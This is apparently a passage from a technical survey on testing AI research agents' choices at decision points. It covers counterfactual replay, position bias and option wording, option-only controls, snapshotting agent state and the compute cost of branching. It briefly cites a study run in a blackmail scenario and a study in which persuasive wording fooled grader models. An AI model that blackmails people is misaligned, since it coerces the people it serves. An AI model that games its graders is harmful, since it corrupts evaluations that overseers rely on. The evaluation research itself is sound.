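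As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, the 35.6% figure is what one would expect if the two measures were unrelated, so it adds little to the correlation. Only 3.3% of documents helped the model that had no history, which left little variation to correlate with anything. The typical deletion changed nothing, and on average deletions made the final answer very slightly better. The researchers also compared each replay with the original run rather than with repeated replays with no documents deleted. Some of the apparent effects may therefore be due to chance, and chance variation would push the correlation towards zero.

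The evidence for how bridge documents work is firmer. Names and terms characteristic of relevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for those found only in irrelevant documents. The study gives good reason to distrust judgments of a step made in isolation, but it is weaker evidence that a third of all documents are crucial.

### How the selection of points skews the result

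The way an experimenter finds decision points also affects what the test can say about the agent. Failed runs are the obvious place to look, but they contain too many bad choices. Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and the agent picks each equally often. Half of its choices are wrong. Among the failed runs, however, the share that followed the worse option is

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6

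An experimenter who looked only at failures would conclude that the agent chooses badly 60% of the time. In the other 40% of failures, the agent had chosen the better option and failed by chance.

Canale and Soulis filtered much more strongly, starting with 792 attempts and keeping 62 failures that recurred when the agent tried again. This sample suits a benchmark of repair, but it can't be used to estimate how often the agents chose badly. Anthropic's detour moments have a similar limit, as does Pan and colleagues' TASTE-BENCH, which contains only points where recorded attempts diverged. Nakash and colleagues avoid favouring failures by taking trajectories in rotation, regardless of outcome.

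Selecting points by high uncertainty produces the opposite error, making the agent's judgment look better than it is. This method misses the choices the agent gets wrong with confidence. If the agent takes the worse option every time, the entropy of its choice is zero, so the point isn't selected.

Choosing points at random avoids both biases, but most points are routine, so most of the compute goes to branches that end alike. A compromise is to sample different kinds of step at different known rates. For example, an experimenter might use a method that needs little compute to flag promising steps, then test half of the flagged steps and 2% of the rest. In the final average, each tested step counts twice if it was flagged and 50 times if it wasn't, which restores the proportions of the original runs. The estimate will be noisy because the few unflagged steps tested carry a lot of weight,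 but testing them can reveal mistakes that the flagging method misses.

### Choices spread over many steps

Some choices happen gradually rather than at a single point. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and picked out reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening sentences of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint, adding a few more each time. The wrong answer usually became more likely gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found that many small chances of changing direction added up over an answer.

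Testing one step at a time can miss a choice. If either of two steps would have been enough to commit the agent to a direction, changing only one of them has no effect.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a method for dividing credit among steps that interact. It uses the Shapley value, a step's average contribution over all the orders in which the steps could be changed. The number of combinations grows quickly, so the method estimates the value from a sample of them. Its tests so far use artificial examples with known answers. A simpler solution is to treat the whole stretch of interacting steps as one decision. The experimenter forks the run before the stretch begins and has each branch keep to its direction until the stretch ends.

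### Choices the agent never noticed

An agent can also make an important choice without treating it as one. *Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and engineers who use agents in their work. All of them had trouble reconstructing what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another found that a wrong if-statement had invalidated a whole experiment.

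Resampling and entropy both miss a choice if the agent does the same thing every time. A second model that knows more about the field may spot it. In 17 of the *ReplayRCA* failures, the agent had never opened any of the attached images. These runs were easier to repair than those in which it had, because the correction was often to open an image. Comparing runs by different agents can also reveal a choice that neither transcript mentions, such as when one agent samples 20 cases and another samples 2,000.

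Strictly, such a point fails the test above, because this agent would not realistically take the other option. To include it, an experimenter can instead require that each option be taken by at least one agent of similar ability. Free continuation is then a better measure than a forced-choice probe, because listing the options would reveal the one the agent overlooked.

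## Writing the options: order, wording and who supplies them

After choosing a decision point, the experimenter has to describe the available directions and put them in some order. The order and wording can change a model's answer even when the directions stay the same. The answer also depends on which directions are listed.

### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to pick an option because of its position in the list. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two possible causes. A model may favour a place, such as the end of the list, which is the most recent text in its context, or a label, such as the letter A, which may be more common than D in ordinary text.

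Researchers first studied position bias in multiple-choice exams. Among the older models in *SCOPE* (2025), the ChatGPT and Llama series chose the first of four options most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to choose the last. Changing the option labels doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) replaced the letters A to D with Cyrillic letters or digits, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still chose the first option only 9–10% of the time.

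The order of the options affects larger and newer models less on exam questions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, asked about 14,000 four-option questions four times each, once with every correct answer at A, once with every correct answer at B, and so on. Moving the correct answer changed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, by up to 56.9 percentage points. For GPT-5.2, the largest change was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2 showed almost no position bias when it reasoned at length before answering.

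Exam questions, however, have clear right answers, and position matters most when the options are close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six models compare pairs of human-rated texts in both orders. On school reading passages, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text both times for 96% of the pairs that were furthest apart in quality, but for only 66% of the closest pairs. When its choice changed with the order, it had nearly always picked the text shown first if the texts were reading passages, and the one shown second if they were student essays. An experimenter therefore can't use the bias measured on one kind of question to correct a model's answers on another.

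Some current models have a strong position bias. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 compared pairs of summaries in both orders. It picked whichever summary came second in 794 pairs, and whichever came first in one. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the counts were 68 and 38. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), eight models compared chatbot responses that contained advertising. Swapping the order produced inconsistent verdicts 31.4% of the time on average, and the lowest rate for any of the models was 24.4%.

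### Asking in both orders

The usual remedy is to ask each question twice, with the options reversed the second time. The experimenter can then count a question as correct only if the model is right in both orders, or average the two results. A model that guesses at random is right both times with probability ½ × ½ = ¼. A model that always picks the first option is right exactly once per question.

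| How the model answers | Right in both orders | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses every time | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks the first option | 0% | 50% |
| Knows 40% of the answers, guesses the rest | 55% | 70% |
| Knows 40% of the answers, picks the first option for the rest | 40% | 70% |

With m options and r different orders, a guesser is right every time with probability (1/m)ʳ.

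Averaging hides the difference between guessing and a position habit. It also makes a biased model look worse at telling options apart than it really is, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *OSCAR*. Let D be the probability that a model picks the first of two equally good options, minus the probability that it picks the second. When options are close in quality, averaging shrinks the model's apparent sensitivity to quality differences to roughly

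apparent sensitivity ≈ true sensitivity × (1 − D²)

If the model picks the first option 90% of the time, D is 0.8 and the apparent sensitivity is 36% of the true figure. The two answers usually cancel out, so only a large difference in quality affects the average. For Llama-4-Scout, averaging left 54% of the sensitivity that Liu and colleagues estimated after allowing for position.

A score that requires the right answer in both orders doesn't show whether a model was inconsistent or consistently wrong. On the 502 questions that Pan and colleagues took from old runs, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.2 were each right in both orders on 254, or 50.6%. But Opus 5 was right in just one order on 51 questions and GLM-5.2 on 101, counting a few unreadable answers as wrong. Averaging accuracy across the two orders gives 55.7% for Opus 5 and 60.7% for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 ran at its highest reasoning setting,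 so long reasoning does not seem to remove the effect of order on close choices, although it did on exam questions.

Brocai and Becker argue that an answer that changes with the order of the options is best read as a tie. One small model, Gemma-3-4B, chose the same reading passage in both orders only 22% of the time. Yet after averaging, its ranking of the passages matched the teachers' ranking about as well as that of GPT-5.4-nano, which was consistent 78% of the time (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69). Gemma kept its choice for just 9% of the closest pairs and 46% of the most distant ones, but its choices on distant pairs were enough to produce a comparable ranking despite its inconsistency on close ones. In a test of research choices, switching between two directions of nearly equal value likewise does little harm. The choice of score does not always matter either. In *ParaPairAudioBench*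 (2026), models ranked in the same order whether they were scored on plain accuracy or credited only for answers that were both consistent and correct.

Some changes have nothing to do with order. Suppose a model picks the better option 80% of the time wherever it stands. It will be right in both orders 64% of the time and change its answer 32% of the time, with no position bias at all. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures this kind of instability by repeating an identical question N times:

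flip rate = 1 − (number of times the most common answer appears) / N

An experimenter can separate random variation in the answers from the effect of position by asking each question several times in each order. The most informative report gives the flip rate and the number of questions answered correctly in both orders, in only one, and in neither.

### Detail, praise and predicted scores

The wording of a choice can affect the answer even more than the order of its options. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), 82 models faced a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflicted. They chose option B 4.3% of the time with one description of the problem and 68.8% of the time with a logically equivalent one.

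Praise has a large effect on some models. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), models chose between software tools based on short descriptions. Adding several kinds of praise to one description raised that tool's share of choices by 44 and 43 percentage points in two small models. Each kind of praise had a smaller effect alone, and a Claude model did not respond to any single kind.

Reversing the order of the options doesn't correct for praise in an option's wording, because the praise moves with the option. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive language to one of two solutions to each mathematics problem and averaged a model's verdicts over both orders. Six of the seven persuasion techniques still raised that solution's win rate.

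Extra detail may have a similar effect, since an option with a named method and a specific target looks better planned. Differences in detail are hard to avoid completely. In the embedding-table question, both options are neutral in tone, but the fine-tuning option has 26 words and the scale sweep has 34, including a numerical target. A model that favoured detail would have picked the sweep, which did worse.

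Including a predicted score in an option is a more serious flaw. If one option "should reach 78%" and the other "should reach 74%", the model can choose just by comparing two untested numbers. Pan and colleagues exclude such predictions from their options, along with praise, blame and expressions of confidence or caution. Results the agent has already measured don't have this problem, but they are in the prefix, so the options don't need to repeat them.

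*Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that prompts with apparently identical instructions sometimes led to different preferences, usually for no reason the researchers could find. It is therefore worth writing two or three wordings of each option and checking that a model's choice stays the same, which takes a few more model calls but no new branches.

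### Showing the options without the prefix

An option-only control tests for clues in the options themselves. The experimenter shows a model the options without the prefix and asks it to choose. If the model is right more often than chance, something in the options points to the answer.

*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four models on three multiple-choice datasets, showing them only the options. In 11 of the 12 model-dataset combinations, the model did better than a strategy of always giving the most common answer.

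A model can pick the right answer from the options alone, either by noticing a shallow clue or by working out the question. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might pick the can because it is the only drink, which would make the question worthless. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling, which is much less of a problem. Similarly, a research agent may know that one technique usually beats another. That knowledge is part of good research judgment, but it doesn't show that the agent understood this particular run. The rise in accuracy when the model also sees the prefix is a better measure of that understanding.

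Even when the options contain a clue, a model may not use it. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions to detect reliance on such clues and found no sign of it in 12 models given both the question and the options.

The control needs every order too, because a position habit can look like a clue. Ovcharov gave models only the answer options from a Ukrainian exam for judges. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance, but it did so by answering A 92% of the time on questions where A was correct 29% of the time. To rule this out, Ovcharov put the correct answer in each position in turn. If a model ignores what the options contain, its accuracies in the four positions must add up to 100%:

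P(correct | answer at A) + P(correct | answer at B) + P(correct | answer at C) + P(correct | answer at D) = 1

This holds however strongly the model favours one position, because each term is how often it picks the corresponding position. GPT-5.6's accuracies added up to 201%, so its choices depended heavily on the options' content. By the same rule, a model that ignores the content of two options averages 50% over both orders.

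### Why discarding the easy questions can backfire

Discarding the questions that one model can answer from the options alone can leave many that another model can still answer that way. Ovcharov gave Claude Haiku 4.5 only the options for 11,990 questions, with eight attempts at each, and dropped those it answered correctly at least five times. On the remaining 8,128, again without the question, Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4%, which is below chance, and GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%, so the filter had removed too many questions for Haiku 4.5 and far too few for GPT-5.6.

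Scores below chance are a problem because they mean the surface clues now point to the wrong answer. Suppose the more technical option is correct in 70 of 100 two-option questions. Discarding those 70 leaves 30 questions in which the more technical option is always wrong. A model that leans towards technical language will do badly on them and one that avoids it will get full marks, regardless of either model's judgment. In one group of Pan and colleagues' two-option questions, a similar filter reduced one model's accuracy without the prefix from 75.6% to 34.7%.

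In the imaginary case, it would be better to keep a random 30 of the 70 questions along with the other 30, so that the clue is right half the time. That works only for clues that the experimenter or the filtering model has found. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to answer GoldenSwag, a cleaned-up version of the HellaSwag benchmark, from the options alone. It reached 93%, compared with 87% on HellaSwag, although GoldenSwag is harder for a model without that training.

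Rewriting the wrong options can overshoot in the same way. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score with only the options shown fell from 38.6% to 16.8%.

Ovcharov did find one format with no detectable clues. In a set of Swiss law exams, the options only refer to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii", and both models he tested scored about as well as guessing. A research probe could sometimes use a similar format. Just before the scale sweep, the agent with the damaged embedding table had listed several ideas in its notes. An experimenter could ask which item on that list to try next, without describing the items again. The wording of the notes could still favour one item, but the experimenter would not have added clues.

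### What a supplied list gives away

Coming up with the right idea is often the hardest part of research, and a model doesn't have to do it if the idea is already in the list of options. Evidence from exams suggests this can matter a lot. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, gave 27 models the same questions with and without answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they could reason with the options in view. For nearly every model, lucky guesses could not explain the difference. Reasoning models worked out an answer and then picked the nearest option in only about 23% of the cases they got right with the options and wrong without them, so that was not the main explanation either.

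Chandak and colleagues also found that several models moved up or down the rankings significantly when they had to write their own answers. Both studies used questions with a single correct answer, whereas a research problem may have several good next steps, so the size of the effect may differ. Even so, a model that recognises a good direction on a list might not have thought of it on its own.

A list can also leave out what the agent would have done on its own. Suppose the two listed options are worth 40 and 42 points, and the agent's own plan, which is not listed, is worth 70. Regret compares the agent's choice only with the other listed options, so if the agent picks the option worth 42, it gets a perfect score of zero regret even though its own plan was better.

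### Sampled options, "none of these" and free proposals

One solution is to take the options from the agent. The experimenter samples the agent's next move repeatedly, as when measuring its uncertainty, and lists the main directions. The list will then probably include the agent's usual choice and contain only options the agent might actually choose.

Options written by hand or taken from a parallel run, even one by the same model, may fit the agent's situation less well than options sampled at the decision point. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences into models' reasoning in their blackmail scenario and looked at the text that followed. Handwritten sentences had no effect on that text 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for sentences the model had produced at the same point. Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than handwritten ones, having no effect 27.6% of the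 time. This evidence is indirect, because nobody offered the models a list of options.

A sampled list, however, contains only the agent's own ideas, so if the agent never proposes the best direction, regret will again look too small. Different models also produce different lists, which makes their scores hard to compare. An experimenter can pool samples from several models and add an expert's suggestion, as long as the expert sees only the prefix. Recording the source of each option lets the experimenter report how often a model chose an idea it had not produced itself.

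A pooled list of options needs rewriting in a single style, preferably by a model from a family that is not under test. Ovcharov found tentative evidence that models recognise their own writing. Without seeing the question, Sonnet 4.6 picked the correct option 38.1% of the time when it had written the wrong ones and 27.4% when people had, though 113 questions were too few to be conclusive. A program should then shuffle the list, because models that write multiple-choice questions tend to put the correct answer in some positions more often than others, as *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) reports.

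A "none of these" option lets a model reject a bad list, but models do not always use it well. Raman and colleagues put such an option into four-option questions and made it correct a quarter of the time. When the models saw the options without the question, reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. Some reasoning models seemed to answer as if the test were a trick. With the question in view, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 rarely chose "none of these" wrongly, but failed to choose it in 42% of the cases where it was correct.

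In a research probe, "none of these" also has no branch value, because it doesn't name a direction. The experimenter can require the model to say what it would do instead, then run that as a new branch. If the tested model is also the agent in the run, the experimenter can let "none of these" mean "carry on as you would have". Its value is then the average score when the agent continues from the saved state without instructions.

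In a free proposal, the model isn't shown the list of options. It describes its next step in a sentence or two, and a second model matches the description to one of the prepared options. Matching can be very reliable when there is a clear answer to compare with. On competition mathematics, Chandak and colleagues found that even a model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker. But they had to drop more than half of the questions in two other benchmarks because, without the options, those questions had no single specific answer.

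Research proposals are likely to be harder to match to the listed options. A vague proposal such as "improve the training data" might fit two options and get credit for whichever turned out best. The instructions should therefore ask for one concrete action, and whoever does the matching should not know the branch values. A new idea might fit none of the options, in which case it needs a branch of its own before anyone can score it.

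Asking a model to propose its own options comes closest to testing whether it can find a good direction, while giving every model the same list makes them easier to compare. The experimenter can do both by copying the saved state, then having one copy make its own proposal and another pick from the list. If the list leads to better choices, the difference shows how much the model gained from seeing the ideas.

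### Repairing a badly written probe

Imagine an agent that is training a model to identify birds from sound recordings. The model is right on 98% of its training recordings but only 71% of new ones, and most of its mistakes are on recordings from a wetland. There are six hours left. The experimenter freezes the run and offers two options:

- A. Carefully relabel the wetland recordings using the proven three-classifier method, which should raise accuracy to 78%.
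- B. Just train a bigger model.

Almost any model would pick A, whichever direction is better. The experimenter could repair the question as follows.

1. Remove the predicted score and the loaded words. "Carefully", "proven" and "just" go, along with the 78%.

2. Give both options the same amount of detail. Each should state one change and what happens next. "Train a bigger model" becomes "Double the current model's layers, then retrain it on the same training recordings."

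3. Find out what the agent would do. The experimenter samples its next move 20 times from the saved state. Eleven samples mix background noise into the training recordings, six relabel recordings and three enlarge the model. The original list had left out the agent's most common choice, so the experimenter adds it.

4. Show the three options to several models without the prefix, in all six possible orders. Suppose they nearly always choose relabelling. It is the only option that mentions the wetland, which suggests that someone has already found a fault there. The experimenter changes "wetland recordings" to "training recordings" and repeats the check. This can happen before anyone runs a branch, because the aim is to see whether the choices cluster on one option, not whether they are correct.

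The list now reads:

- Mix recorded background noise into the training recordings, then retrain the current model.
- Relabel the training recordings that three classifiers dispute, then retrain the current model.
- Double the current model's layers, then retrain it on the same training recordings.

5. Ask in three orders, so that each option appears once in each position. If only a correct answer in all three counts, guessing scores (1/3)³, or about 3.7%, and always picking the same position scores zero. Several repeats in each order show how much the answers vary by chance.

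6. Ask a separate copy of the tested model for its own next step, without showing it the list. If it proposes filtering the wind out of the wetland recordings, the experimenter adds a fourth branch for that idea. Without that branch, nobody would know whether the best direction was on the list.

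## Saving an agent's state and paying for each branch

After writing the options, the experimenter has to start every branch from the same point. This requires an accurate copy of the agent's working environment and enough computing power to finish the work several times.

### What two branches must share

Take the agent that was training a model to identify birds from sound recordings. A copy of its situation has to include:

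- the files, such as recordings, scripts, logs and saved models
- the installed software packages, in the same versions
- the running processes, including the terminal session with its current folder and settings
- any databases the agent has filled or changed
- training jobs and the contents of GPU (graphics processor) memory
- random seeds, the numbers from which programs generate their random draws
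- the agent's context
- the remaining budget, here six hours

All branches should keep the random draws made before the fork, such as which recordings went into the test set. Each rollout needs new seeds after the fork, because repeated rollouts that all trained with the same seed would understate the role of luck.

A branch can fail because part of the agent's state was not restored. Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, took 50 command-line tasks that an agent had completed, interrupted each run once at a random point, restored part of its state and replayed the remaining actions. When only the conversation was restored, 6% of the tasks succeeded. Restoring the files as well raised this to 48%, and the other tasks needed something that had been in memory. When a live model continued the run instead of a replay, only 34% of tasks succeeded with the conversation and files restored.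 The agent sometimes noticed that something was missing, and its attempts to fix the problem took the run further off course. In a test of research choices, incomplete restoration would make an option that relied on a running process look worse than one that started a new program.

Databases are easy to miss when saving an agent's state because they often sit outside the code folder. *Returning to Development States* (Graviet and Shah, 2026) tested snapshots from Daytona, a company that sells sandboxes (isolated environments for agents to work in). Graviet and Shah built a repair task that depended on a database outside the code folder. Four of five new agents finished the task from a full snapshot, but none of five finished it from a copy of the code changes alone.

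Those new agents lacked the first agent's context, which can also matter. On another task, one agent that took over a half-finished machine used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful attempt from scratch used about 90,000. A branch that starts with an empty context measures which direction is better for a new agent, and the answer may be different for the agent that did the earlier work.

All the parts of the saved state must also come from the same moment. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring the files while leaving a process running means the process still holds file contents that no longer exist on disk. For agents that use a desktop, *TClone* (2026) adds windows, the clipboard and the display to these parts.

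The agent's context also has to match the restored environment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) updates the context with a description of the restored state and of how earlier attempts from that point ended. This helps an agent search for a solution, but it would spoil a test because the second branch would start with knowledge of how the first ended.

### What a snapshot cannot restore

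A snapshot saves only what is inside the sandbox. Between one branch and the next, a website may change, or the company that hosts the agent's language model may update the model. Restoring the snapshot also doesn't delete records that the first branch added to an outside service or recall emails that it sent.

Guo and colleagues handle some outside services by recording an undo action for each change. Before the agent alters rows in a remote database, for example, their system stores the original rows so that it can restore them. This works only where an undo action exists, and it does not reverse changes made by other people.

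Another solution is to replace the outside world with a recording. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses a frozen copy of the package index, so installing a package always produces the same files. For the few tasks whose tests contact websites, it replays responses recorded while the known correct solution ran, and excludes the task if a request doesn't match the recording. But a research agent that takes a new direction will often look up something nobody recorded. The experimenter could restrict every branch to a fixed collection of documents, which makes the comparison fair but changes the task.

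Logins may expire while a saved state is in storage, but the experimenter can still restore the agent's time allowance. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), does this when it resumes an interrupted run. According to AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect restores the totals for time and tokens already used and leaves the interruption out of the time total.

### A definition of forkable

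*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* defines a forkable environment formally. Let s be the current state, σ (sigma) the operation that saves it and ρ (rho) the operation that restores it. The environment is forkable at horizon h if, for every fixed sequence of h actions,

P(τ | ρ(σ(s)), a₁, …, a_h) = P(τ | s, a₁, …, a_h)

where P is probability and τ is the trajectory that the actions produce. In words, if someone carried out the same h actions many times from the original state and many times from the restored copy, there would be no systematic difference between the two sets of results.

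A run in the copy can still score differently from a run in the original, since training a model twice with different seeds gives two different scores. The environment is forkable as long as scores from the copy vary in the same way as scores from the original. The length of the branch matters because some faults take time to appear. If a login expires after an hour, the copy may be good enough for a ten-minute branch but not for a ten-hour one.

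An experimenter can't try every sequence of actions, so a practical check is to restore the state, repeat the agent's original actions and compare the results with the original run.

### Current tools and their speed

DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, has released StateFork, a common set of commands for building an environment, running programs in it, and saving and restoring its state. It works with several existing methods, including containers (packages of files and programs that run in isolation) and virtual machines (complete simulated computers), so an experimenter can switch methods without rewriting the agent.

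The group also built Waypoint, which saves files, processes and the terminal session together. In DAPLab's own comparison on command-line tasks, the same search algorithm did worse with a method that saved files and processes but not the terminal session than with one that saved only files. DAPLab attributes this to slower snapshots and to agents being confused by the missing terminal state. With Waypoint, the search took under ten minutes to match the best of 20 independent runs, while those runs took more than two hours.

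*Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) proposes building branches into the operating system. Each branch starts from the original files and stores only its own changes. When one branch succeeds, it can commit its changes to the original, which cancels the others. A test of research choices needs every branch to finish, so the experimenter would have to score the branches without committing any. BranchFS, the part that already works, isolates only files. Wang and Zheng have designed but not yet built a system call to handle processes, and their system does not undo network actions.

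The table shows speeds published by three groups. Wang and Zheng measured BranchFS. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured Podman and Waypoint (then called Checkpoint-lite) in *Agentic Data Environments*. Dong and colleagues measured the rest. The groups used different machines and workloads, so only figures from the same group are directly comparable.

| Method | What it saves | Time |
|---|---|---|
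| BranchFS | Files | 0.3 ms to create a branch |
| Waypoint | Files | 66 ms to save |
| Waypoint | 1 GB of files and memory | 1.46 s to save |
| Podman with CRIU, a tool for saving processes | 1 GB of files and memory | 8.84 s to save |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 11 ms to save, 2 ms to restore |
| E2B | A whole virtual machine | 1.07 s to save, 0.42 s to restore |
| CubeSandbox | A whole virtual machine | 0.84 s to save, 0.64 s to restore |
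| Copying files and repeating earlier actions | Files only | 14.2 s to restore |

### Copying a half-finished training run

The fastest of these methods rely on little changing between snapshots. In the software-repair runs that Dong and colleagues studied, an average step changed about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the process memory. A tool can store only those changes and let all the copies share the rest.

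Ordinary training changes nearly every weight in a model at every update, so copies taken at different moments have little to share. The weights are also only part of what needs saving. Adam, a common training algorithm, keeps two extra numbers for each weight. At four bytes per number, one copy of a model with a billion weights takes up

10⁹ × 3 × 4 bytes = 12 GB

The copy must also include the position in the training data, the current learning rate (the size of each update) and the state of the random-number generators. Without these, training will continue, but not as the original run would have.

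Most of this is in GPU memory, whereas the times in the table are for files and ordinary memory. Even ordinary memory can be slow to save. Wu and colleagues took 47 seconds to save 64 processes of 1 GB each at the same time on one machine.

Inspect shows some of the practical problems. It saves an agent's messages and chosen folders, but not running processes or memory, and it always leaves out cache folders, where many programs keep downloaded models. It also waits for the agent's current tool call to finish before saving, so if an agent starts a five-hour training job and waits for the result, Inspect can't save anything until the job ends. Its checkpoints are meant for crash recovery, and a retry resumes from the latest one rather than from a point the experimenter chooses.

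Forking is simplest when no training is running. But some research choices are about a run in progress, such as whether to stop a disappointing training job or let it finish. Testing that choice requires a copy of the half-trained model, because continuing to train it is one of the options. The experimenter can get this copy from the checkpoint files that many training scripts write at regular intervals, provided they contain more than the weights.

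### What a decision point costs

The cost of testing one decision point is

C = m × K × (r + w)

where m is the number of options, K the number of rollouts of each, r the cost of restoring the state once and w the cost of the remaining work. The right value of K depends on how much the results vary.

Early decision points cost the most because more work remains. Suppose a run lasts ten hours, and the experimenter tests three options with five rollouts each. If restoring takes one minute, a decision point after the first hour costs

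3 × 5 × (1 minute + 9 hours) ≈ 135 hours

Testing a decision point five hours into a run takes about 75 hours, and testing one nine hours in takes about 15. Restoring the saved state accounts for only 15 minutes of each total. When branches last for hours, it hardly matters whether a restore takes two milliseconds or a minute, so the experimenter should choose the tool that saves the most complete state.

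Branching from a late decision point saves no time if the only way to reach it is to repeat all the earlier work. Restoring the state then takes longer as the remaining work shrinks, so each of the 15 rollouts takes about ten hours wherever the decision point is.

If the same agent finishes the branches, the original run counts as one rollout of the option it took, so the experimenter needs one fewer new rollout. This doesn't apply if the experimenter chose the decision point because of how the run ended.

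### Counterfactual Rollout Replay

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* uses the original run in this way, but to train a model rather than test one. The 14-billion-parameter model learns to fix problems in code repositories. An attempt scores 1 if the finished code passes hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't.

In the standard training method, the model makes eight attempts at each task, and every step in an attempt gets the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the average of the eight. This penalises a good step in a failed attempt as much as the mistake that caused the failure. The new method gives as many as four steps in each attempt their own credit.

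1. A selector scores each step by H × (1 + 0.6 × type). H is the model's uncertainty about the action, and "type" runs from 0 for reading a file to 1 for editing one. The selector ignores steps where H is 0.4 or less and takes the four highest scores from the rest.

2. The system restores the state before each selected step and samples from the same model until it proposes a different action.

3. The model carries out this alternative and continues to the end, and the hidden tests run again.

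4. The credit for the original action is the original score minus the new one:

credit = R(original) − R(alternative)

The credit can be 1, 0 or −1. In one example, the agent had to fix a numerical-precision bug. At its third step it opened the test file, found the relevant tolerance there and fixed the bug. In the branch, it opened the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance and failed. Opening the test file therefore received a credit of 1.

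Averaged over many reruns, the credit equals the value of the original action minus the average value of the alternatives the model would propose. Regret instead compares an action with the best option. A single credit can also be due entirely to chance. If both actions lead to success 40% of the time, the two scores will differ in 2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48% of cases.

Random behaviour in the environment would add further noise, so the researchers filtered the tasks first. They ran each task's known correct solution three times, with different seeds and the tests in a different order, and kept the task only if the test results were identical. This removed 6.8% of the candidates from one collection and 9.4% from another, leaving 3,472 tasks. Three reruns can't catch everything. A test that fails at random one time in ten gives the same result three times in a row with probability

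0.9³ + 0.1³ ≈ 0.73

The filter also checks only the correct solution, while a branch may run code that behaves less predictably.

### The price of the branches, and what they gained

A full training run took 321 hours of computing on H100s, which are high-end GPUs. The ordinary attempts used 164 of those hours, the branches 133 and the updates to the model 24. The standard method needed 188 hours for the same 24,000 attempts.

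To make the comparison fair, the researchers kept training with the standard method until both methods had used about 40 hours on the same eight-GPU machine. Averaged over three training runs, the model trained with branches then solved 41.7% of the 500 software problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for the standard method. The extra time helped the standard method very little, since it had already reached 36.4% after 23.5 hours.

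The advantage depends on branches using little compute. In shorter training runs of 48 GPU-hours each, the researchers multiplied the compute used for saving, restoring and rerunning. The new method led by 2.8 percentage points at the normal amount and by 1.4 points at twice that amount. At four times the normal amount, it was 0.2 points behind because it had time for fewer than half as many attempts. Each figure comes from one training run, so the exact point at which the lead disappears is uncertain.

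Another experiment suggests that the credits contain information about individual steps. The researchers ran the same kind of branches but used them only to replace an attempt with a more successful one before training. With 48 GPU-hours per run, the resulting model solved 34.4% of the tasks, compared with 36.2% when the branches supplied credits and 33.3% with no branches.

These results show that an automated system can fork agents mid-run tens of thousands of times and get a useful signal from the outcomes, but not that the model became better at choosing research directions. Many of the selected steps are small, such as choosing which file to open, and the tasks have clear pass-or-fail outcomes. A research direction may take many steps to carry out and usually leads to a graded score.

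Training can also tolerate more random error than a test can, because much of the error in individual credits averages out over as many as 96,000 branches. A test that judges a model's choice at each of 50 decision points needs a reliable answer at every one, which takes several rollouts per option.

Those rollouts also take far more computing in research. Assuming every attempt had its full four branches, each branch in the training run used only about five seconds of GPU time on average, partly because the system ran many at once. Suppose a research branch takes five GPU-hours. Testing 50 decision points, with three options per point and five rollouts per option, would require 750 branches and 3,750 GPU-hours. That is nearly 12 times the computing used for the whole training run, for less than 1% as many branches.

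## Choosing which agent finishes each branch

An agent has to carry out the remaining work in each branch, and the choice of agent can affect which option comes out best. A weaker agent may waste its time on a direction that would work well for a skilled one.

### How the better option can reverse

Suppose a run could continue with either an ambitious new training method or a modest adjustment to the current one. The table gives each option's chance of success under two continuation policies.

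| Who finishes the branch | Ambitious option | Modest option | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak agent | 15% | 40% | Modest, by 25 points |
| Strong agent | 70% | 45% | Ambitious, by 25 points |

A model that picks the ambitious option has zero regret if the strong agent finishes the branches and a regret of 25 points if the weak one does. Averaging over the two agents doesn't show which option is better, because both options average 42.5% even though they aren't tied for either agent.

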